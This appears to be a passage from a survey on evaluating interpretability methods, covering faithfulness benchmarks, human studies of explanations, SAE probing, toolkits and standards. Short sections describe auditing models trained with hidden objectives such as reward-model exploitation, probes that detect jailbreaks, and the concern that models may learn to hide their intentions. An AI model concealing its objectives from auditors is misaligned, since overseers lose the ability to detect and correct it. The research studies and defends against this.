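Researchers can also test an explanation of a whole decision by using it to predict behaviour. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* with CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which is based on the survival game Crafter. They trained three agents with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a question such as why the agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

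A language model reads the explanation and derives five predictions from it. Each prediction specifies a change to the game state and the action the agent should then take. Researchers make each change and run the agent, and the score is the share of predictions that match the agent's actual behaviour.

Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, drafts an explanation, tests its claims on the agent and removes those that fail. It scored 0.46, against 0.20 for the strongest baseline, a dashboard of standard explanation tools. A language model that did not test its claims scored 0.14, although its explanations received 0.99 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance. When general self-reflection replaced the tests, FAX scored 0.18, so its advantage came from testing the claims.

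The score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements in an explanation are true. The tests are based on the explanation being scored, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. FAX also checks its claims by editing game states and running the agent, much as the benchmark does, which may give FAX an advantage over methods that work differently.

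## Do interpretability methods help people and solve practical tasks?

People who see a model's predictions usually do little better when they are also given explanations. On practical tasks, simpler techniques have often matched or beaten newer interpretability methods. There are exceptions, and how much a method helps depends heavily on the task and the baseline.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation by how close a test comes to real use:

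| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | People predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A proxy metric, such as the number of rules in a model |

Deletion curves, circuit scores and SAE reconstruction are all functionally grounded, meaning they use proxies instead of experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that a type of model or explanation works. Those experiments are scarce. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), researchers rarely run application-grounded tests of language-model explanations, because each test takes a long time and applies to a single use.

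Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building a large table to learn which proxies to trust. Each row would be a real task, each column a method, and each cell the method's measured performance on that task. Patterns in the table might show, for example, that tasks with similar time pressure need similar explanations. They acknowledge that filling the table would be expensive, since every cell needs its own experiment.

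### Can people predict what a model will do?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested how well 32 students could do this for two models, collecting 2,166 responses. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The researchers balanced the data so that students could not succeed by giving the correct answer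 instead of predicting the model's output.

Besides LIME, they tested Anchor, which gives a rule under which the prediction stays the same, and a prototype model, which shows the most similar known case. A decision-boundary method shows the edits that would flip the prediction, and a composite combines all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same responses grouped first by data and then by test:

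| Explanation | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. Even these may be due to chance, because about one of the 20 comparisons would be significant if no explanation helped. The study was also too small to rule out useful effects in the other comparisons. The 95% interval for LIME on the income data runs from about 2 to 20 points.

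The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether an explanation helped. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Developers who choose explanations by asking users which they prefer may therefore choose ones that don't help.

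People in such a design may improve through practice, since the explanations always come second. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by assigning each of their 1,150 participants to one condition. Participants saw five images with the model's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its output on seven new images without any heatmaps. They did this three times. The usefulness of a method after *K* training images is

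*U*(*K*) = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them.

A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The researchers tested six attribution methods in three situations. These are the accuracies in the last round:

| Situation | No heatmaps | Best method | Methods with a significant benefit overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, where the model relies on the background | 62.9% | 84.1% (Grad-CAM) | 3 of 6 |
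| Leaves from two plant families | 78.6% | 86.3% (SmoothGrad) | 3 of 6 |
| Two species of fox that the model often confuses | 58.8% | 62.6% (gradient times input) | None |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM's usefulness in the last round was 84.1/62.9, or about 1.34. Yet Grad-CAM put only 9% of its relevance on the right object in the CLEVR-XAI benchmark. A coarse heatmap may be enough to show that a model relies on snow.

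Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured by deletion, and found a weak and possibly negative relationship. With only six methods and three datasets, this is little evidence that faithfulness harms usefulness, but it does show that a good deletion score does not guarantee a useful explanation.

They explain the fox result by arguing that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model uses, but not which properties of those parts matter. If the model distinguishes the foxes by their ears, a perfectly faithful heatmap highlights the ears of both, and the viewer still doesn't know whether shape, size or colour matters. Consistent with this, methods were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two classes.

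### Do explanations improve decisions?

People can understand a model better without making better use of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

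In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following the model would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants on typical apartments.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, which made the predicted price far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake *less* than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

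Too much information seems to be the cause. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better when they had to make their own estimates before seeing the model. The harm therefore seems to depend on how and when people see the formula, both of which a designer can change.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show how much explanations help on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on classification tasks. He measured effects as standardised mean differences,

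SMD = (average with support − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation.

| Comparison | Participants | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, AI with explanations adds about 5 points, but the explanations themselves contribute less than 1 point. Even that may be an overestimate, because the effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals.

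*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, however, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). Gains over people alone were larger in experiments with explanations, which seems to conflict with Haag's result. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experiments also differed in other ways. Haag compared AI with and without explanations, so his estimate is better evidence of what explanations add.

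Individual studies show the same range. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 participants identified biological species in photographs. AI predictions made them more accurate, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, and participants were no better at the task afterwards without the AI. By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that explanations helped people spot defective electronic products without slowing them down. Explanations can therefore be worth having on some tasks, even though their average effect is small. For heatmaps, a 2025 systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the properties of the explanations had surprisingly little influence.

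### Why can trust rise without accuracy?

Trust improves decisions only if people trust right answers more than wrong ones. For a yes-or-no decision in which a person either accepts or reverses the AI's answer,

accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*),

where *p* is the AI's accuracy, *r* is the share of its right answers that the person accepts and *w* is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a user accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so 80 decisions are correct. With explanations, the user accepts 75 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Acceptance has risen from 80 cases to 90, but 80 decisions are still correct.

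In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), participants used an AI system that recognised activities in videos. Accurate explanations improved their performance, but they performed worse with inaccurate explanations than with none.

Explanations don't raise trust much either. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and people's answers may not match their behavior. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature formula than in the hidden eight-feature model, but relied on both equally.

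Whether people check an AI's answer may depend on how much effort checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats reliance as a decision in which people weigh effort against benefits. To measure how much people valued explanations, one experiment had participants choose between doing a task with the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with a suggestion and an explanation for a varying amount. They valued explanations more when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to understand. People have little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the task themselves.

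### Do sparse autoencoders beat ordinary probes?

Some interpretability methods can be tested without human participants, by comparing them with other tools for the same job. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compares probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with probes trained on the model's raw activations. If SAE features match meaningful concepts, they should help most when training data are scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differ from the training data.

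On average across datasets, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on raw activations in each of these conditions. Because they did win on some datasets, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also tested whether it helps to have them available alongside ordinary methods, but found no combination that consistently beat one made only of ordinary methods. SAEs also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results.

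The lead researchers describe this pattern in a post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Early results favoured SAEs several times, but each time the advantage disappeared once the researchers had put enough work into the baseline. They also suspect that reconstruction error is a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported similar results for a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. SAE probes did worse on the new jailbreaks than ordinary linear probes, which needed little compute and performed very well. This was despite the fact that a probe using only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in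 the training prompts. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

SAEs also did poorly at steering on AxBench, where prompting far outperformed them. But probing is a hard test for SAEs, because it requires labelled examples of what people are looking for. SAEs might be more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

### Can investigators find a hidden behaviour?

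In auditing exercises, researchers deliberately train an unwanted behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In the best-known case, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Three of the four investigating teams found the objective. They had access to the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth team could only chat with the model.

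The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and used prompts to elicit revealing answers. The comparison shows the value of greater access, so it can't isolate how much interpretability contributed. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

*AuditBench* (2026) allows larger comparisons because it includes 56 models with planted behaviours of 14 kinds. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so researchers can measure how much each tool helps. Some tools that examine a model's internals helped, but the agent did best with tools that only required conversing with the model. Even tools that produced good evidence on their own did not always help the agent, which has to decide when to use them and how to interpret their output.

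Both exercises used planted answers, so success in them may not carry over to behaviours that arise by accident, as with the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested.

### Should methods have to pay off now?

Results like these contributed to a dispute about what interpretability research is for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers should choose a task with a measurable result that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest method first, and use complex ones only where simple ones fail. The main argument for this approach is that researchers can easily mislead themselves without such a test, as the disappearance of SAE probes' advantages illustrates.

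In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for the opposite priority. He thinks a full understanding of networks is worth pursuing before it has practical uses, because it is more likely to carry over to future systems. On this view, a probe that detects today's jailbreaks is useful but reveals little about how a very different model would fail. Gao also argues that ambitious work does provide feedback, because researchers can measure whether their circuits are becoming simpler and more faithful.

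The disagreement is partly about whether to trust these internal measures. Circuit scores change with the type of ablation, and many different circuits can pass the same test, so researchers could improve the scores for years without getting closer to the truth. This is a good reason to want outside checks, but a pragmatic researcher's tasks can mislead too. If asking a model about its intentions works well today, asking will score well on a benchmark until a model learns to hide its intentions.

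Lee and colleagues suggest standards that both sides could accept, namely that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A prediction about how a model will behave in an untested situation can clearly turn out to be wrong, even if it has no immediate practical value. They also cite a practical success in which medical experts improved a concept bottleneck model's assessments of arthritis by correcting the concepts it had identified in knee X-rays. This approach works only where experts have already chosen and labelled the concepts.

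### What does a failure show?

A method can fail a practical test because it is bad, because the task doesn't suit it or because a simpler method already works well. In DeepMind's test, ordinary probes were so accurate that even a perfect SAE could hardly have beaten them, so a tie would have been weak evidence for or against SAEs. But the SAE probes did worse, which suggests a fault in the SAEs themselves. Ordinary probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations also did worse on new jailbreaks, so the SAEs had apparently lost information useful for the task.

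That result is about particular SAEs, and others might do better. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers found using chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Such a failure may reflect the SAE's training data.

The fox experiment is different because its explanations could not express the answer. Better heatmaps would probably not have helped, so it is fairer to conclude that the task needs another type of explanation.

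An explanation may fail to help because it lacks useful information or because people don't use the information it contains. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) separates these cases by calculating how well an ideal user could do with the available information and comparing this with how well people do. It applies this method to two earlier studies, one on identifying deceptive texts and one on judging the sentiment of texts. Ideal use of the information in the texts' features could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's prediction alone.

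Suppose people are 60% accurate with the AI's prediction and 61% accurate when they also see an explanation. If an ideal user could reach 75%, the explanation contains useful information that people are missing, and a clearer presentation or some training might help. If an ideal user could reach only 62%, a better presentation could add at most one percentage point, so the developer needs a different explanation.

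## What has standardisation achieved?

Standardisation has made it easier to repeat tests of interpretability methods and compare the results with simple baselines, but researchers still disagree about what the tests should measure. The most developed standards are shared software and leaderboards for attribution methods. Researchers have also proposed common protocols, and official bodies have written guidance and laws about explanations.

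### Shared software for attribution methods

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, complained that researchers kept inventing their own tests of attribution methods, with different settings and preprocessing, and reached results that were hard to compare. Their response was a free Python toolkit with more than 30 metrics. Three other well-known libraries had only five between them. Quantus sorts its metrics into six groups:

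- **Faithfulness:** whether features with higher scores affect the output more.
- **Robustness:** whether the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly.
- **Localisation:** whether the highlighted evidence falls on a marked region, such as an object's outline.
- **Complexity:** whether the explanation uses few features.
- **Randomisation:** whether the explanation changes when researchers randomise the model or the training labels.
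- **Axiomatic:** whether the explanation has certain mathematical properties.

Other researchers have adopted these groups. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several types of data, uses them to classify objective metrics.

Quantus leaves the choice of metric to the user. Hedström and colleagues warn that no metric suits every task and that results can depend heavily on a metric's settings. Quantus can vary a setting, such as the values that replace removed pixels, and show how the ranking of methods changes.

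Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, fixed more of the experiment. Their benchmark for tabular data supplies the datasets, trained models, six attribution methods, a random baseline and public leaderboards. These are some of the results for a logistic regression model trained on home-equity credit data:

| Method | Share of top features that match the answer key | Change in output when top features are altered (PGI) |
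|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.039 |

SHAP looks hardly better than random because the benchmark compares its output with the model's coefficients, while SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to a particular prediction. Suppose the coefficients for income and debt are 2 and 1, and an applicant's values, measured from the average, are 0.1 and 3. Income has the larger coefficient, but debt contributes far more to this applicant's score (3 against 0.2). Barr and colleagues compared explanations with contributions instead. So even for the simplest model, two careful benchmarks can define the correct explanation differently.

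OpenXAI also measures stability by altering an input slightly and recording how much the explanation changes. On German credit data, SmoothGrad scored 8.87 on a logarithmic scale where lower is better, compared with −0.01 for plain gradients and 12.84 for random scores. SmoothGrad had matched the answer key perfectly, so a user who needs stable explanations would choose a different method from one who looks only at faithfulness.

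### Do the results hold elsewhere?

Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, checked whether different toolkits give the same score for the same explanation. They computed infidelity for three explanations of one handwritten digit, using each toolkit's default settings:

| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
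| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

The toolkits ranked the explanations in the same order, but their infidelity scores differed by factors of thousands because the toolkits alter the input differently by default. A score therefore means little unless researchers report the toolkit, its version and the settings, as Le and colleagues recommend. Le and colleagues tested only one image, so the toolkits might not always agree on the order.

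They also surveyed 17 toolkits, which together contained 86 metrics. No toolkit covered more than six of the 12 qualities on their list, and five qualities had no metric at all, including whether an explanation is relevant to the user's needs. Some of these five qualities probably have to be tested in studies with people rather than by software.

The largest comparison is LATEC, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics on images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds (sets of points that describe a shape), with 7,560 combinations in all. Most methods kept a similar rank when the dataset or model architecture changed within one type of data, but ranks changed a lot between types. For example, LIME's median rank for faithfulness was 16th of 17 on images but 6th of 14 on point clouds.

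Metrics that supposedly measured the same quality also disagreed. On images, an attention-based method ranked first on three of the 11 faithfulness metrics and last on another. Klein and colleagues therefore rank the methods on each metric, average the ranks and report how much they vary.

They recommend starting with Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that none of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had tested. They say it consistently ranks near the top for faithfulness and robustness. Their table supports this for images and, less strongly, for volumes, but on point clouds its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 of 14, slightly worse than the middle.

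Averaging more metrics does not necessarily make a ranking more reliable. On the volume data, three of the faithfulness metrics put all 17 methods in the same order, and much of it matches the order in which the table lists them. This may reflect tied scores rather than real agreement. Klein and colleagues also found that the complexity metrics treat each pixel separately and so rate compact, blob-like heatmaps as complex. They released all their heatmaps and scores, so other researchers can investigate these problems.

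*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings of methods often changed between settings, though they were very consistent between checkpoints from the same training run. Its platform, Meta-Rank, tests eight methods on six model architectures and four image datasets by removing either the most or the least important pixels first. Earlier proposals for making evaluation more consistent worked no better than baselines on this wider range of models and data. LATEC's rankings may look steadier partly because they combine many metrics. Users should still test the leading methods on their own type of model.

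*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) identifies another influential setting, the score a pixel needs to count as highlighted when a heatmap is compared with a marked region. Researchers often choose this threshold themselves, and their choice can reverse the ranking of methods because low thresholds favour gradient-based ones. The paper instead combines the results from all thresholds. This removes an arbitrary choice, but the model may still have used something outside the marked region.

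### Are the toolkits still maintained?

In a 2022 check, Le and colleagues rated Quantus five out of five for maintenance and OpenXAI four. *OpenXAI* had promised regular updates, including text and image datasets. By March 2026, however, SourcePulse's tracking page for the software, *OpenXAI by AI4LIFE-GROUP*, listed the last change as a year old and showed no new issues or proposed changes in the previous month.

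Quantus has lasted better. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* shows a major update in mid-2025, after a gap of more than a year. The update made several metrics faster and added initial support for text classifiers built on language models. In December 2025, Good First Issue's *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus* listed 58 open issues and no code changes after 21 July. Some researchers also build on Quantus, and *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025), for example, released its new way of measuring explanation quality as part of it.

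### A protocol for mechanistic claims

Mechanistic interpretability has benchmarks for particular kinds of result, but no common way to report them. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction, circuits by how well they recover a behaviour, and steering vectors by changes in the output, although people can use all three to steer a model. They also criticise researchers for choosing favourable examples and leaving out simple baselines. Their 2026 survey proposes five dimensions on which to test any method:

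| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Share of inputs on which changing those parts has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between random seeds or between paraphrases |
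| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance after ablation |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model |

The formulas for causal validity are the most concrete. If *S* is a set of components and *m* measures performance on the behaviour, then

necessity = 1 − E[*m*(model with *S* ablated)] / E[*m*(whole model)]

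sufficiency = E[*m*(model with everything except *S* ablated)] / E[*m*(whole model)].

Suppose a model favours "Mary" over "John" by an average of 3.5. If ablating a circuit reduces this lead to 0.7, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 0.7/3.5 = 0.8. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 2.8, its sufficiency is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8.

These scores can be misleading. GPT-2 small's name mover heads would have a necessity of just 0.05, because backup heads compensate for their loss. Sufficiency can be too high if performance stays above zero when every component is ablated. On four-option questions, a model that normally answers 90% correctly may then get 25% by guessing, which would give an empty circuit a sufficiency of 0.25/0.90, or about 0.28. MIB avoids this by subtracting the empty circuit's score. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each circuit with random sets of components of the same size,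 which would also reveal the problem.

Specificity is the effect that changing *S* has on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours. If the effect is 2.0 on the names task and 0.5 on each of four control tasks, specificity is 2.0/4.0 = 0.5. The result depends on which controls researchers choose.

The full protocol has five steps:

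1. Specify the model, layers and behaviour, and write a behavioural test with clear criteria for success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, single neurons or supervised probes.
3. Apply the method several times with different random seeds and settings.
4. Measure all five dimensions.
5. Report all the results, including failures, unexplained behaviour and comparisons with the baselines.

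Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics may suit some cases better, that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that results depend on the task. Testing everything is expensive, especially with human participants. They call the framework a starting point for standardisation.

The lack of agreed thresholds matters most, because a study can follow every step and still leave readers unsure whether its claim passed. Lee and colleagues argue that a falsifiable claim needs clear criteria for success or failure. Researchers could set these criteria by stating, before they run the tests, which scores would make them abandon an explanation. The reporting steps are useful even without agreed thresholds, because they make it harder to hide a weak baseline or an unstable result.

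### Official standards and the law

The main official documents describe what explanations should achieve but largely leave the choice of test to others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Under these principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, make them understandable to the intended users, reflect its actual process accurately and operate only within the limits of its knowledge. The second and third principles correspond roughly to usefulness and faithfulness. The principles are voluntary and set no minimum score for either.

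ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification from two international standards bodies, describes approaches to meeting the explainability needs of different groups, such as developers and users. In 2024, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2894, a guide to the architecture of explainable AI systems. IEEE defines a guide as a document that suggests good practice without imposing requirements. Both documents can give organisations a common vocabulary, but this does not establish whether a particular heatmap or circuit is adequate.

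The EU's AI Act is binding, although its provisions apply in stages. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

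Neither article names an attribution method, a faithfulness metric or a threshold. An organisation could comply with the wording in several ways that give people different reasons, as with US credit-denial notices. A fixed metric would be easier to enforce, but the evidence so far hardly justifies writing one into law. Infidelity scores, for example, depend on the toolkit, and deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Requiring organisations to document what they claim an explanation shows and how they tested it would be more realistic.

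### Gains and costs

The clearest gain from common standards is that weak results are harder to hide. Newer methods have repeatedly looked less impressive when compared with simple baselines such as random scores, single neurons and plain prompting. On MIB, for example, SAE features generally did no better than neurons at locating causal variables. Shared code also let Chanin audit SAEBench's metrics and find that two of them were unreliable, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

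Mueller and colleagues go further, saying that *MIB*'s results increase their confidence in the field's progress. This seems justified for finding influential components in the tasks they tested, where newer methods clearly beat random scores and often beat older methods. It is less clear that the progress extends to current frontier models, since *MIB*'s largest model has 8 billion parameters. Some of its test sets are also small. Arad and colleagues report that the private multiple-choice set has only 50 questions, so a few answers can change a score noticeably.

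MIB includes a model-task pair only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. This makes sense for studying how a model does a task well, but a method that succeeds on these pairs may not explain why a model fails.

Only four teams entered the 2025 shared task, so the rankings support only limited conclusions. The leaderboard remains open, but a method's absence from it doesn't indicate how good the method is. Teams with more computing power can also run more computationally demanding methods on more of the benchmark.

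A benchmark has to stay fixed if researchers want to compare results over several years, but this also gives them time to tune their methods to it. MIB's private test data make it harder to memorise the answers, but researchers can still train a method directly for the metric, as the method at the top of the circuit leaderboard does. Replacing the metric would reduce this advantage but make earlier results incomparable with new ones. Benchmark maintainers could keep the old tasks for continuity and regularly add new models and private tasks, though someone would have to fund and do that work.
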